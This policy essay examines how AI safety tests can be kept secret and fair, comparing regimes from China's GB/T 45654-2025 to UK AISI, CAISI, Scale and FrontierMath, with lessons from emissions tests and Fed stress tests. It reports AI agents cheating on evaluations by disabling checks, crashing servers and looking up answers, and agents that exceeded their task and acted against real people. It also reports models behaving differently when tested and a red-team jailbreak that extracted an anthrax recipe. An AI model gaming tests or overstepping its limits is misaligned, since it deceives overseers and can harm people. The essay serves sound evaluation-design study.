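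Workplace inspections seem to have longer-lasting effects. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Johnson and colleagues found a similar effect for the federal safety agency, with 9% fewer serious injuries over the five years after a random inspection.

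The designs of these studies affect what they can detect. The hospital study compares each hospital with itself a few weeks earlier or later, which is a good way to find a temporary effect, such as a nurse's extra attention that may be gone by the following week. The Californian study compares inspected workplaces with uninspected ones over several years, so it can find lasting changes, such as a safety guard that a factory fits to a saw after an inspection and still has five years later.

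The audit condition described earlier concerns deterrence, but none of these comparisons measures how well the threat of an inspection deters firms that have not had one. All the hospitals knew inspectors could arrive, and Levine notes that his method leaves out any effect of the threat on other workplaces. The closest evidence is probably from the auditors in Gujarat, who became more honest when they knew engineers would repeat a fifth of their readings, although their pay and their relationship with the factories changed too. Near the end of that experiment, the engineers also made surprise measurements at some factories under the old rules. Auditors with a client that had recently received such a visit then reported more accurately at other factories under those rules, which suggests that the risk of a check had some effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

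Levine also testified that a company's injury records can be a misleading measure of whether inspections work. Inspectors often find poor records and make companies improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace is safer. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims, which inspections do not affect in this way. An AI audit could similarly push a developer to log more incidents, and a regulator that relied on the developer's reports might conclude that the audit had made models more dangerous. The regulator would need an independent measure, such as user complaints to a public agency.

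### Cars built for a known test

A surprise visit is of little use if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, in laboratory tests. In a standard test, the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The cars' software detected this from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and only then ran the pollution controls at full strength.

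Researchers at West Virginia University connected portable instruments to the exhaust pipes of three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within it, so it was possible to meet the limit in normal driving.

In 2015, after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under conditions that drivers could normally encounter, without telling them in advance what those tests would be. It also kept the standard laboratory test. Using both is sensible because the fixed test allows a fair comparison between cars, and the unannounced tests show whether the fixed test still predicts emissions on the road. Running the standard test on cars bought at random from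 dealers would not have exposed Volkswagen, because those cars carried the same software as the ones it submitted for testing.

A manufacturer can also do well on a known test without any deception. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, rates cars by crashing them. In one of its tests, the front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier. In a 2016 study, the institute took small SUVs rated "good" in this test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Most protected the passenger less well than the driver.

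Drivers did get better protection, and it is reasonable to start with the driver's seat because it is always occupied. But buyers who assumed the rating covered the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger's seat. The institute found the weakness by moving the barrier to the passenger's side. Secret or unannounced tests on the driver's side would have missed it, because they would have produced the same good rating.

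AI regulators could run similar mirror-image tests cheaply. For instance, they could take the typed English requests from a required test and give them to the model in Swahili or by voice. These tests would work like the audit items in school examinations and need the same kind of baseline.

### Arranging an AI audit

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a regulator should choose the auditors of AI models and fix their fees. J-PAL reports that Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor regulators can influence the choice. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. AI developers, rather than taxpayers, could likewise pay for theirs, as long as they cannot choose the auditor, bargain over the fee or withhold it. The regulator should also compare the fee with the cost of the work. If a testing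 plan requires 150 hours from experts and the fee covers 40, the auditor is probably leaving something out.

Random assignment is harder when there are few qualified auditors and each needs months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated fields, such as financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for more than a year at a time. An AI auditor might also hope to sell the developer other services later, which would give it a reason to be lenient even under random assignment. The regulator could forbid such sales for a few years after an audit.

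The auditors' work would also be easier to check than it was in Gujarat. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer can get different readings ten days apart. If the developer keeps a fixed copy of the model, a second auditor can test exactly the same thing. Suppose an auditor reports every model as 2 percentage points safer than it is. When two auditors each use 400 fresh questions on a model that gives safe answers about 95% of the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a single comparison would not reveal the bias. Averaging 20 such comparisons reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points, which would make a 2-point bias obvious. The regulator should judge auditors on their record across many audits and be slow to accuse one over a single result.

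Even an honest auditor can end up testing a different system from the one the public uses. A developer might supply a version with an extra safety filter, more computing time per answer, or different hidden instructions. The regulator can ask for a digital fingerprint of the model file and a record of its settings, and compare them with those of the public service. This would expose a substitute model, but not one that behaves differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did and as some AI models can.

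To look for both problems, the regulator can repeat the West Virginia comparison by sending similar requests through the official audit channel and through ordinary customer accounts. If the model gives safe answers to 98% of 1,000 requests in the audit and 93% of 1,000 from ordinary accounts, the 5-point difference is more than five times its standard error. The cause may be innocent, such as a filter that failed that week, so this result would justify an investigation rather than an automatic penalty. Repeating the comparison a month after the audit would also show whether an improvement had lasted, which the hospital study suggests is not guaranteed.

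Undercover testing only works if the regulator's accounts look like those of ordinary customers. A new account that sends 1,000 dangerous requests in an hour will stand out under any name. The regulator could spread the requests over 100 accounts, so that each sends ten test requests among 200 everyday ones over several weeks. That would add 20,000 harmless requests, which should still cost much less than the time of expert red-teamers. The law would have to permit this, because a developer's terms of use may forbid false identities or attempts to get around safeguards. An undercover tester also sees only what a customer sees. To find out what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation, so the developer will know about the audit.

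## Who holds the test questions in current AI testing regimes

An independent auditor can do little if the developer has already seen or written the questions. Some current AI testing regimes leave the questions to the developer, and others keep them inside a government body. The rest rely on private organizations, some of which also do business with the developers they test.

### Developers who write their own questions

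China has made a developer-written test part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which covers generative AI services offered to the public and took effect in November 2025. The main requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of 31 listed risks, such as promoting terrorism, gender discrimination and disclosing trade secrets, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard also suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky output, use it to optimize the model, and then retest it.

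That is a good way to find and fix problems. But the provider also builds the questions for the safety assessment, and if it uses one bank for both purposes, it tests the model on its own training material. An appendix describes three sets of questions for the assessment:

- **Generated content:** at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that concern political values or discrimination and 20 on each of the others.
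- **Questions the model should refuse:** at least 500, covering those same 17 risks.
- **Questions the model should answer:** at least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, its history, religion, gender and health.

The provider should update all three at least once a month. The update clauses set no minimum number of new questions, so replacing one question in 2,000 would arguably comply. Even replacing every question would do little to prevent teaching to the test, because the provider also writes the new questions. Monthly updates are more useful for keeping up with new risks.

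The standard grew out of a technical document that the same committee published in February 2024. It required testers to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and at least 300 from each of the other two. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and, to guard against needless refusals, no more than 5% of those it should answer. The random draw is a weaker safeguard, because a provider that has trained on all 2,000 questions is prepared for any sample of them.

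With a single pass mark for generated content, a model can also pass while failing every question on one subject. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism, a model that answers all 50 unacceptably loses only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question on four subjects of that size and still score 90% if it made no other mistakes.

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates, so it is not binding on its own, and the appendix with the question banks is only for reference. But Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public AI services that could shape public opinion. According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing, among other work, so a provider that ignores it may have trouble launching its service. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures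 are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they replace their models.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was putting large batches of questions to companies' models itself rather than relying only on the companies' own results. These questions are a held-out test if officials keep them from the companies.

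The two kinds of test are most informative together. Say a model gives acceptable answers to 97% of a provider's 2,000 questions but only 88% of 400 questions written by officials. The 9-point gap is more than five times its standard error. The officials could use older models, as described earlier, to check whether their questions are simply harder.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted the standard. These companies know what is practical to test, but they also had a say in how hard the test would be for their own models.

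The European Union's AI Act leaves most testing to developers too. A company whose general-purpose model poses what the act calls systemic risk must evaluate the model with standardized, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The act sets no pass mark and supplies no questions. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 also asks companies to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

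Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission test a model itself if the company's documents are not enough to judge the model's compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts, request access to the model, including the source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from August 2026, so it has hardly any experience with such tests. Article 92 allows the Commission to use secret questions of its own, but only on the models it decides to investigate.

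Audits of developers, which Illinois has taken up in a bill, SB 315, can still leave developers in control of the test questions. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety plan without finding out whether the model had trained on those tests. The auditor would learn more by also writing a few hundred new questions and comparing the model's results on them with its results on the developer's tests.

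AI companies still do much of the safety testing of their own models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The article describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might respond well to the first question but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

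Developers are well placed to discover gaps like this because they can test a model throughout training and know its weak points. But they have less reason to add the harder test to a required assessment if their models already pass the easier one. A regulator could let developers keep their own tests for finding problems while it uses different questions to decide whether a model passes.

### Tests that governments hold

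The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one of the best-protected AI tests, an evaluation of face recognition software. Developers send NIST a working copy of their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The test images, which include visa photos and police mugshots, stay with NIST. One part of the evaluation tests whether software can tell if two photos show the same person, and each developer can submit new software for that part only once every four months.

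Because NIST runs the software itself, no provider can log the questions. The limit on submissions also reduces what developers can learn from their scores. At three submissions a year, a developer gets 30 attempts in ten years. If the test had 100,000 independent comparisons, the random-guessing attack described earlier would raise a score by only about half a percentage point after 30 attempts.

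The protection doesn't cover everything a buyer might want to know. A company can submit software that differs from the product it sells, and software that does well on visa photos may do poorly on blurry images from a shop's security camera. NIST's evaluation is also voluntary, and it measures software but doesn't approve it for sale.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would find this arrangement hard to copy for the largest AI models, because they need far more computing power than face recognition software and developers guard the model files closely. If a model stays on the developer's computers, the test questions have to be sent there, so AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. It also wants to tell developers enough about its methods for them to trust the results and fix problems, without revealing the methods in full.

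Inside AISI, staff see only what they need for their work. Each group with access has a list of named members, and AISI uses code names for the main AI companies and for each test of an unreleased model. These rules protect developers' trade secrets as well as AISI's questions.

AISI also takes precautions against fooling itself. Its testers adjust their prompts and software to bring out everything a model can do. Making these adjustments on the tasks used for scoring could lead them to overestimate the model's ability, so AISI uses separate tasks for the two steps. It also writes down its methods and drafts the form of its report before it gets access to the model, which makes it harder for testers to change the scoring after seeing the results.

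To measure what a model could do if misused, AISI asks the developer for a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to turn off other safeguards. AISI therefore can't do this testing without the developer knowing.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's red team tested a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. The team used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

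Sharing an attack with the developer makes the model safer, but that attack can then no longer serve as a reliable test. If the developer blocks the particular program AISI used, the model will resist that program in the next test even if a slightly different one would still succeed. A regulator that shared attacks with developers and also set a pass mark would need to decide whether a model passes using attacks the developer hasn't seen.

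AISI neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. In 2024 the institute considered the science too young to certify that a system is safe. It also depends on developers for access, and American officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay that access for models they launched in September 2026, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

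### Cheating in CAISI's test logs

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In late 2025 it searched the records of its past tests for cheating by AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, even if the model breaks no stated rule.

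They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough on a website. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring. The table shows how often CAISI found that a model had succeeded by cheating.

| Test | What the agents did | Kind of cheating | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
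| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw in question | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They are shares of all logs, including failed attempts, so cheating can make up a larger share of the successes. If models had succeeded in 20% of the CVE-Bench logs, the 4.8% with cheating would be almost a quarter of the successes.

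Keeping the questions secret would have prevented only some of this cheating. Nobody could have posted a walkthrough for a hacking exercise that had never been public. But crashing the server would have worked just as well on a secret task, because the scoring program accepted a crash as proof of success. That happened on CVE-Bench, which had by far the highest rate of cheating, so fixing the scoring would probably have prevented more cheating than hiding the questions.

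Cheating in these tests makes a model look more capable than it is. If a model cheats on a test of hacking ability, a regulator could restrict it even though it is less dangerous than its score suggests. Cheating could also let an unreliable AI agent pass a test of its competence to repair hospital software.

Other testers have found larger effects. One is Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs AI tests. According to CAISI's *Background*, models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many public tests. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help, but Scale had also caught models looking up answers. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic wrote impossible versions of common tests that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally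 cheated more.

CAISI contributed to the problem by giving unclear instructions. On Cybench, it did not tell models that looking up answers was forbidden. On CVE-Bench, it told them not to look for more information about the flaw, even though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the new instructions allow models to inspect the source code and warn them that crashing the server by other means counts as failure.

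To enforce such rules, CAISI gives several AI models the intended solution, has them review each log, and has people check what they flag. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases that go unflagged. CAISI also suggests adding scoring checks that the tested model doesn't know about. On a programming task, for instance, a hidden check could run the program on numbers that the visible checks don't use, to catch programs that only store the expected answers.

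CAISI now runs its programming tests without internet access, but in hacking tests it allows agents to install software and visit certain approved sites. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers had not, so their scores were not strictly comparable. CAISI discovered this only by reading the other testers' logs.

CAISI recommends that testers share logs so that others can find mistakes, but a tester can publish the logs for a representative part of the test and keep the rest confidential. If the questions are secret, the tester can still publish the settings it used and how it checked for cheating. CAISI also suggests giving out solutions only on request, because published solutions could end up in training data.

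### When a government stops testing or publishing

AI agents have broken into outside organizations' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in August 2026. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests that month after agents in one of its own tests went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them.

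The pause was probably right, but if British law had required AISI to test every model before release, a developer with a model ready in mid-August might have had to wait about six weeks. The government could have waived the test, but the model would then have been released without the evidence the law was meant to provide. A law that gives one body sole control of a test should therefore specify what happens if that body can't run it, for example by allowing a second laboratory to take over the secret questions.

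Tighter internet controls may also change what a test measures. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Without it, an agent may fail at tasks it could complete for an attacker, so the model could look safer than it is. CAISI's restrictions, meant to stop agents from finding answers, carry the same risk. A tester could reduce the risk by building a closed copy of the websites and software an attacker would need, but this takes a lot of work and the copy is never complete.

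In the United States, CAISI continued to test models in 2026 but stopped publishing its results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told it in June to halt its public assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent leader in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

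Critics cited in that article worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and it could use more. But more money wouldn't resolve the critics' concern, because if both the questions and the results are secret, the public can't tell whether the government has kept quiet about a model that did badly.

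CAISI's tests have little legal force. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but that developers can choose whether to take part. When CAISI expanded its voluntary tests earlier that year, Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear what standards CAISI would apply. Developers can't prepare for a vague test as easily as for a precise one, but they also can't know what they have to improve, and they can skip a voluntary test altogether.

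### Private test holders and their customers

Governments with small testing budgets may turn to private companies for help. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

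Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale therefore kept the DualChem questions private. But if Scale reached the 30 models through their providers' online services, the providers may have logged the questions, so CAISSI would need either promises from each provider or new questions for the next round.

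Scale also runs its own rankings, called SEAL, with private questions. When it launched them in 2024, it said it would list a developer's model only the first time that developer encountered the questions. This rule addresses logging, because a developer can't use questions logged in one test to prepare its next model for the same ranking. Scale therefore needs new questions to compare a developer's next model fairly, and it said it would update the tests regularly.

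Scale has a conflict of interest because it sells training data to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks. In 2025, Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In response to concerns about the deal, Scale said it remained independent and would not share other customers' confidential data with Meta.

That reply covers deliberate sharing, but a company that writes both tests and training data could still share test content unintentionally if some of the same experts work on both. A chemist who has just written 50 secret test questions could write very similar training questions for a customer the following month, without copying anything or meaning to help. To prevent this, a regulator could require a test supplier to use separate staff for each and to search the training data it sells for questions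 that resemble the test.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, faces a different conflict with its AILuminate safety benchmark. Its members include AI developers, who therefore help run an organization that grades their products. Because the members compete with each other, each has a reason to object if another sees the questions early, which is a protection that a single company lacks. This competition protects less against a weakness that all members share, since none of them would benefit from a test that makes every model look bad.

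The first version of AILuminate had 12,000 practice prompts, which developers could obtain, and another 12,000 hidden prompts for the official grade. Developers can therefore look for problems without exposing the hidden prompts. MLCommons can compare a model's scores on the two sets to look for signs that it was trained on the practice prompts.

A small gap is harder to interpret, because the official prompts cover the same kinds of hazard in the same style as the practice set, much like the parallel form in the American school district. MLCommons could add some audit items in a style that the practice set doesn't contain. The double-blind pilot on one of Google's models was meant to address a separate problem, which is keeping the official prompts hidden from the provider during a test.

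The best-known dispute about a private test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems secret to avoid contamination. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, OpenAI's funding of the test became public. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known.

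Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results.

OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but outsiders could not verify it. Seeing the problems could also help a developer that does not train on them. The developer could use them to choose between several versions of a model, or notice that many require a certain branch of mathematics and look for more training material on it.

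The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it. The earlier result may still have been honest, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have allowed more computing time in its own test, and the set of problems had changed. The episode shows why a regulator should run the official test itself, on the released model and with settings fixed beforehand.

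A small secret set is a weak check on a developer that has seen the rest of a test. If a developer has seen 250 problems but not another 50, a model that solves about 25% of both sets can score up to 13 percentage points higher on one by chance, so an unfair advantage of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Epoch would have needed to withhold hundreds of problems to detect it reliably, which is expensive when expert mathematicians have to write each one.

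That expense helps explain why private test holders accept money from developers. Few other organizations can afford to commission hundreds of problems from leading mathematicians, and those with the most money often have a model to test. A common fund, like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors, could pay for AI tests. All the large developers would contribute, and none would get access to the questions in return. Test holders should also publish who paid for a test and who has seen which parts of it. This would not reveal any questions, and other developers and the public could take it into account when they read the scores.

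### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who holds the questions | Secrecy | Refresh rule | Legal force | Known failures or weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | The provider; officials have also used their own | None from the provider for its own bank | At least monthly, with no minimum number of new questions | Recommended standard that supports a compulsory filing | Providers can train on the questions they use for assessment |
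| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can run its own tests under Article 92 | Up to the developer or the Commission | No fixed schedule for replacing questions | Binding duty to evaluate, without a pass mark | Little experience with the Commission's power to test |
| NIST face recognition tests | NIST | High: NIST runs the software on its own computers | New image sets from time to time | Voluntary | The tested software may differ from the product on sale |
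| UK AISI | AISI | Full method secret; depends partly on developers not logging tests | Red-teamers change their attacks as they work | Voluntary; AISI cannot approve or ban models | Pause in high-risk hacking tests in 2026; access depends on developers |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | CAISSI, sometimes with a private partner | Mixed: it uses public and non-public tests | Changes tasks and rules after finding loopholes | Voluntary | Cheating by agents; stopped publishing results in 2026 |
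| MLCommons AILuminate | An industry consortium | Practice prompts available, official prompts hidden | New versions of the benchmark | Voluntary | Members include companies whose models it grades |
| Scale's SEAL | Scale AI | Private questions; a first-encounter rule for new entries | Regular updates, according to Scale | Voluntary | Scale sells data to developers, and Meta owns 49% of it |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI; OpenAI has access to most of the original problems | Most problems secret from the public | Epoch has added harder problems | Voluntary | Late disclosure of OpenAI's funding and access |

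## How a developer can challenge a secret test

Most government AI tests today are voluntary, so a developer can usually ignore an unfair result. But a developer that fails a mandatory test may have to keep its model off the market, and it will want to know which answers were wrong and why. The regulator can't fully explain this without revealing part of the test. American bank regulators have faced the same problem for years, and in September 2026 they settled it mostly in favor of disclosure.

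### The secret models behind bank stress tests

Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. The Fed describes the recession with 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, and uses 21 models to convert them into each bank's losses and income over nine quarters, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The recession is like an exam question, and the models are like the marking scheme.

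Since 2020, the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement, the shareholders' money it must hold against losses. Suppose a bank's capital equals 12% of its risk-weighted assets, and the Fed estimates that this would fall to 9% in the recession. If the bank also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of those assets over a year, it must hold a "stress capital buffer" of 3.5% on top of the basic minimum. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, an error of half a percentage point in the estimate changes the requirement by $5 billion.

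The Fed published each year's hypothetical recession before running the test, and from 2019 it also described the general structure of the models and their main variables. It kept the full equations secret, partly because it worried that banks would game them. A bank that thought its buffer was too high had 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider, and the Fed alone decided whether to hold a hearing. Without the equations, the bank could dispute the result but could hardly show which step in the calculation was wrong.

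In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment, as American agencies generally must before they make a binding rule. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, thought publication would be a mistake. But in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he accepted that the legal case for it depends on the test being used to set capital requirements.

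That same month, the Fed promised to disclose its models, and in October 2025 it proposed detailed rules for doing so. Under the proposal, it would publish the equations and coefficients every year, explain its choices, and invite comments on each year's hypothetical recession and on any material change to a model. In February 2026 it froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models first. It adopted final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

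The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes together to roughly halve year-to-year swings in capital requirements.

### Due process or a weaker test

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the proposal on due process grounds. She said in a Federal Reserve press release (2025) that regulated firms should be subject to clear rules and that the Fed should not shield capital requirements from public scrutiny. According to the release, results had varied a lot from year to year with the design of the recession, which made the requirements volatile.

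Volatility is a weak argument for disclosure, because the Fed can reduce it by averaging results without revealing anything. Due process is a stronger argument, because a bank that has the equations can recalculate its own result and point to the step it disputes. But the October proposal left the appeal procedure unchanged, with the same 15 days and no right to a hearing, and only asked the public how to improve it. Banks would have better arguments but would still have to make them to the Fed, which ran the test.

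The Fed's staff suggest other benefits in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025): academics and analysts could find weaknesses in the models, and banks could plan their capital better. This would also reduce the excessive caution that Leitner and Williams predict under secrecy.

Barr compared full disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance. His most concrete example of gaming was the "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s, which were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would soon have become prohibitive.

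Banks gamed the Fed's stress tests even while the full models were secret, because they needed to know only that the Fed would test them against a deep recession. Publishing the equations also lets them look for any asset whose risk the models underestimate. Leitner and Williams warn that banks may then crowd into the same assets, which Barr thinks could make the whole financial system less stable.

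Barr also expected public comments to weaken the test gradually. Banks will object when a model overestimates their losses but not when it underestimates them. If the Fed corrects only the mistakes that banks point out, capital requirements can only fall. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about 115 billion dollars in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a stricter model of banks' revenue to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last because that model relies on figures the banks supply.

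His other worry was that the test would stagnate. Under the proposal, the Fed must invite comments before making any model change that would move one bank's capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hotels were so empty that the Fed had to adjust its models partway through a test to get sensible estimates of losses on property loans. If a similar adjustment met either threshold, the Fed would have to ask for comments first, and the test might be over by the time it had answered them.

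The freeze in February 2026 was an early sign of such delays. Bowman said the freeze would let the Fed correct deficiencies in its models before using them again. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), objecting that banks would keep outdated buffers although the Fed was about to collect newer information on their risks. A regulator that doubts its own test shouldn't enforce the results, but banks whose risks had grown since the previous test benefited from the delay.

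An AI regulator could adapt the rule on material changes to reduce such delays. It could replace individual questions at any time and invite comments only when a new version of the test would change the scores of several older models by more than, say, 2 percentage points. It should apply that limit to the total of all changes made in one year. The Fed's proposal assesses each change separately, so four changes that each worsened a bank's result by 0.15 points could add up to 0.6 points without any public comment, provided that each had a small enough effect on the average bank.

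### Why the Fed fixes the balance sheet first

The Fed still wants to keep banks from preparing for a particular recession. Under its proposal, the calendar for the 2028 test would be:

1. **30 September 2027:** The Fed will test each bank's balance sheet as it stands on this date.
2. **By 15 October 2027:** The Fed publishes a draft of the recession and takes comments for at least 30 days.
3. **By 15 February 2028:** It publishes the final version.
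4. **By 15 May 2028:** It publishes full documentation of the models.
5. **By 30 June 2028:** It publishes the results.

Previously, the Fed tested balance sheets from 31 December and published the recession scenario the following February. If it had kept that date and published a draft scenario in October, banks would have had more than two months to change their holdings. A bank that read in October that commercial property prices would fall by 39%, as in the 2026 scenario, could sell property loans in December and buy similar ones in January. Its projected losses would fall, but for most of the year it would be just as exposed to a property crash. With a balance-sheet date of 30 September, the bank would see the draft too late to change the balance sheet being tested.

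The final rules also change the calendar, and they probably keep this order because they largely follow the proposals. The 2026 test used a different order. The Fed published the draft recession scenario in October 2025, when its rules still set 31 December as the balance-sheet date, and the final scenario was very similar. Banks therefore had almost ten weeks to prepare, although the freeze meant that preparing could not lower their buffers.

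Fixing the date protects only what banks don't yet know on that date. They will already have the previous year's models and can buy assets whose losses those models underestimate in any recession. They will also have a good idea of the recession in the test, because the proposal includes guides to how the Fed chooses nine of the main domestic variables.

Banks with large trading operations face an additional test, in which the Fed applies a sudden market shock to the positions they hold on one day. The proposal lets the Fed choose that day from a 12-month window ending on 1 October, so the day will usually have passed before the Fed publishes the shock. If banks don't know the day in advance, they can't adjust their positions to look safer on it.

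An AI regulator could freeze the model in the same way, as in the sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose. The developer would deposit its model, settings and safety filters before the regulator revealed what this year's test covers. But the Fed takes nine months to go from the balance sheet to the results, and an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. The regulator would do better to take comments on the general design well beforehand and ask for the deposit only a few days before the test.

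### Two older disputes over secret questions

A 1979 New York law gave college applicants far more information about their tests than the banks had about theirs before 2025. Companies that ran admission tests had to file the questions and correct answers with the state within 30 days of releasing the scores. Test takers could also request both, along with a copy of their own answers.

Disclosure exposed mistakes that the examiners had missed. In 1981, a high-school student in Florida showed that the official answer to a geometry question on the Preliminary SAT, which the examiners had also begun to release, was wrong. The examiners raised about 240,000 scores. Testing companies objected that they could not reuse a question once it was public. The Association of American Medical Colleges sued, arguing that disclosure would infringe the copyright in its admission test. In 1980, a federal court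 blocked the state from applying the disclosure rules to that test while the case continued.

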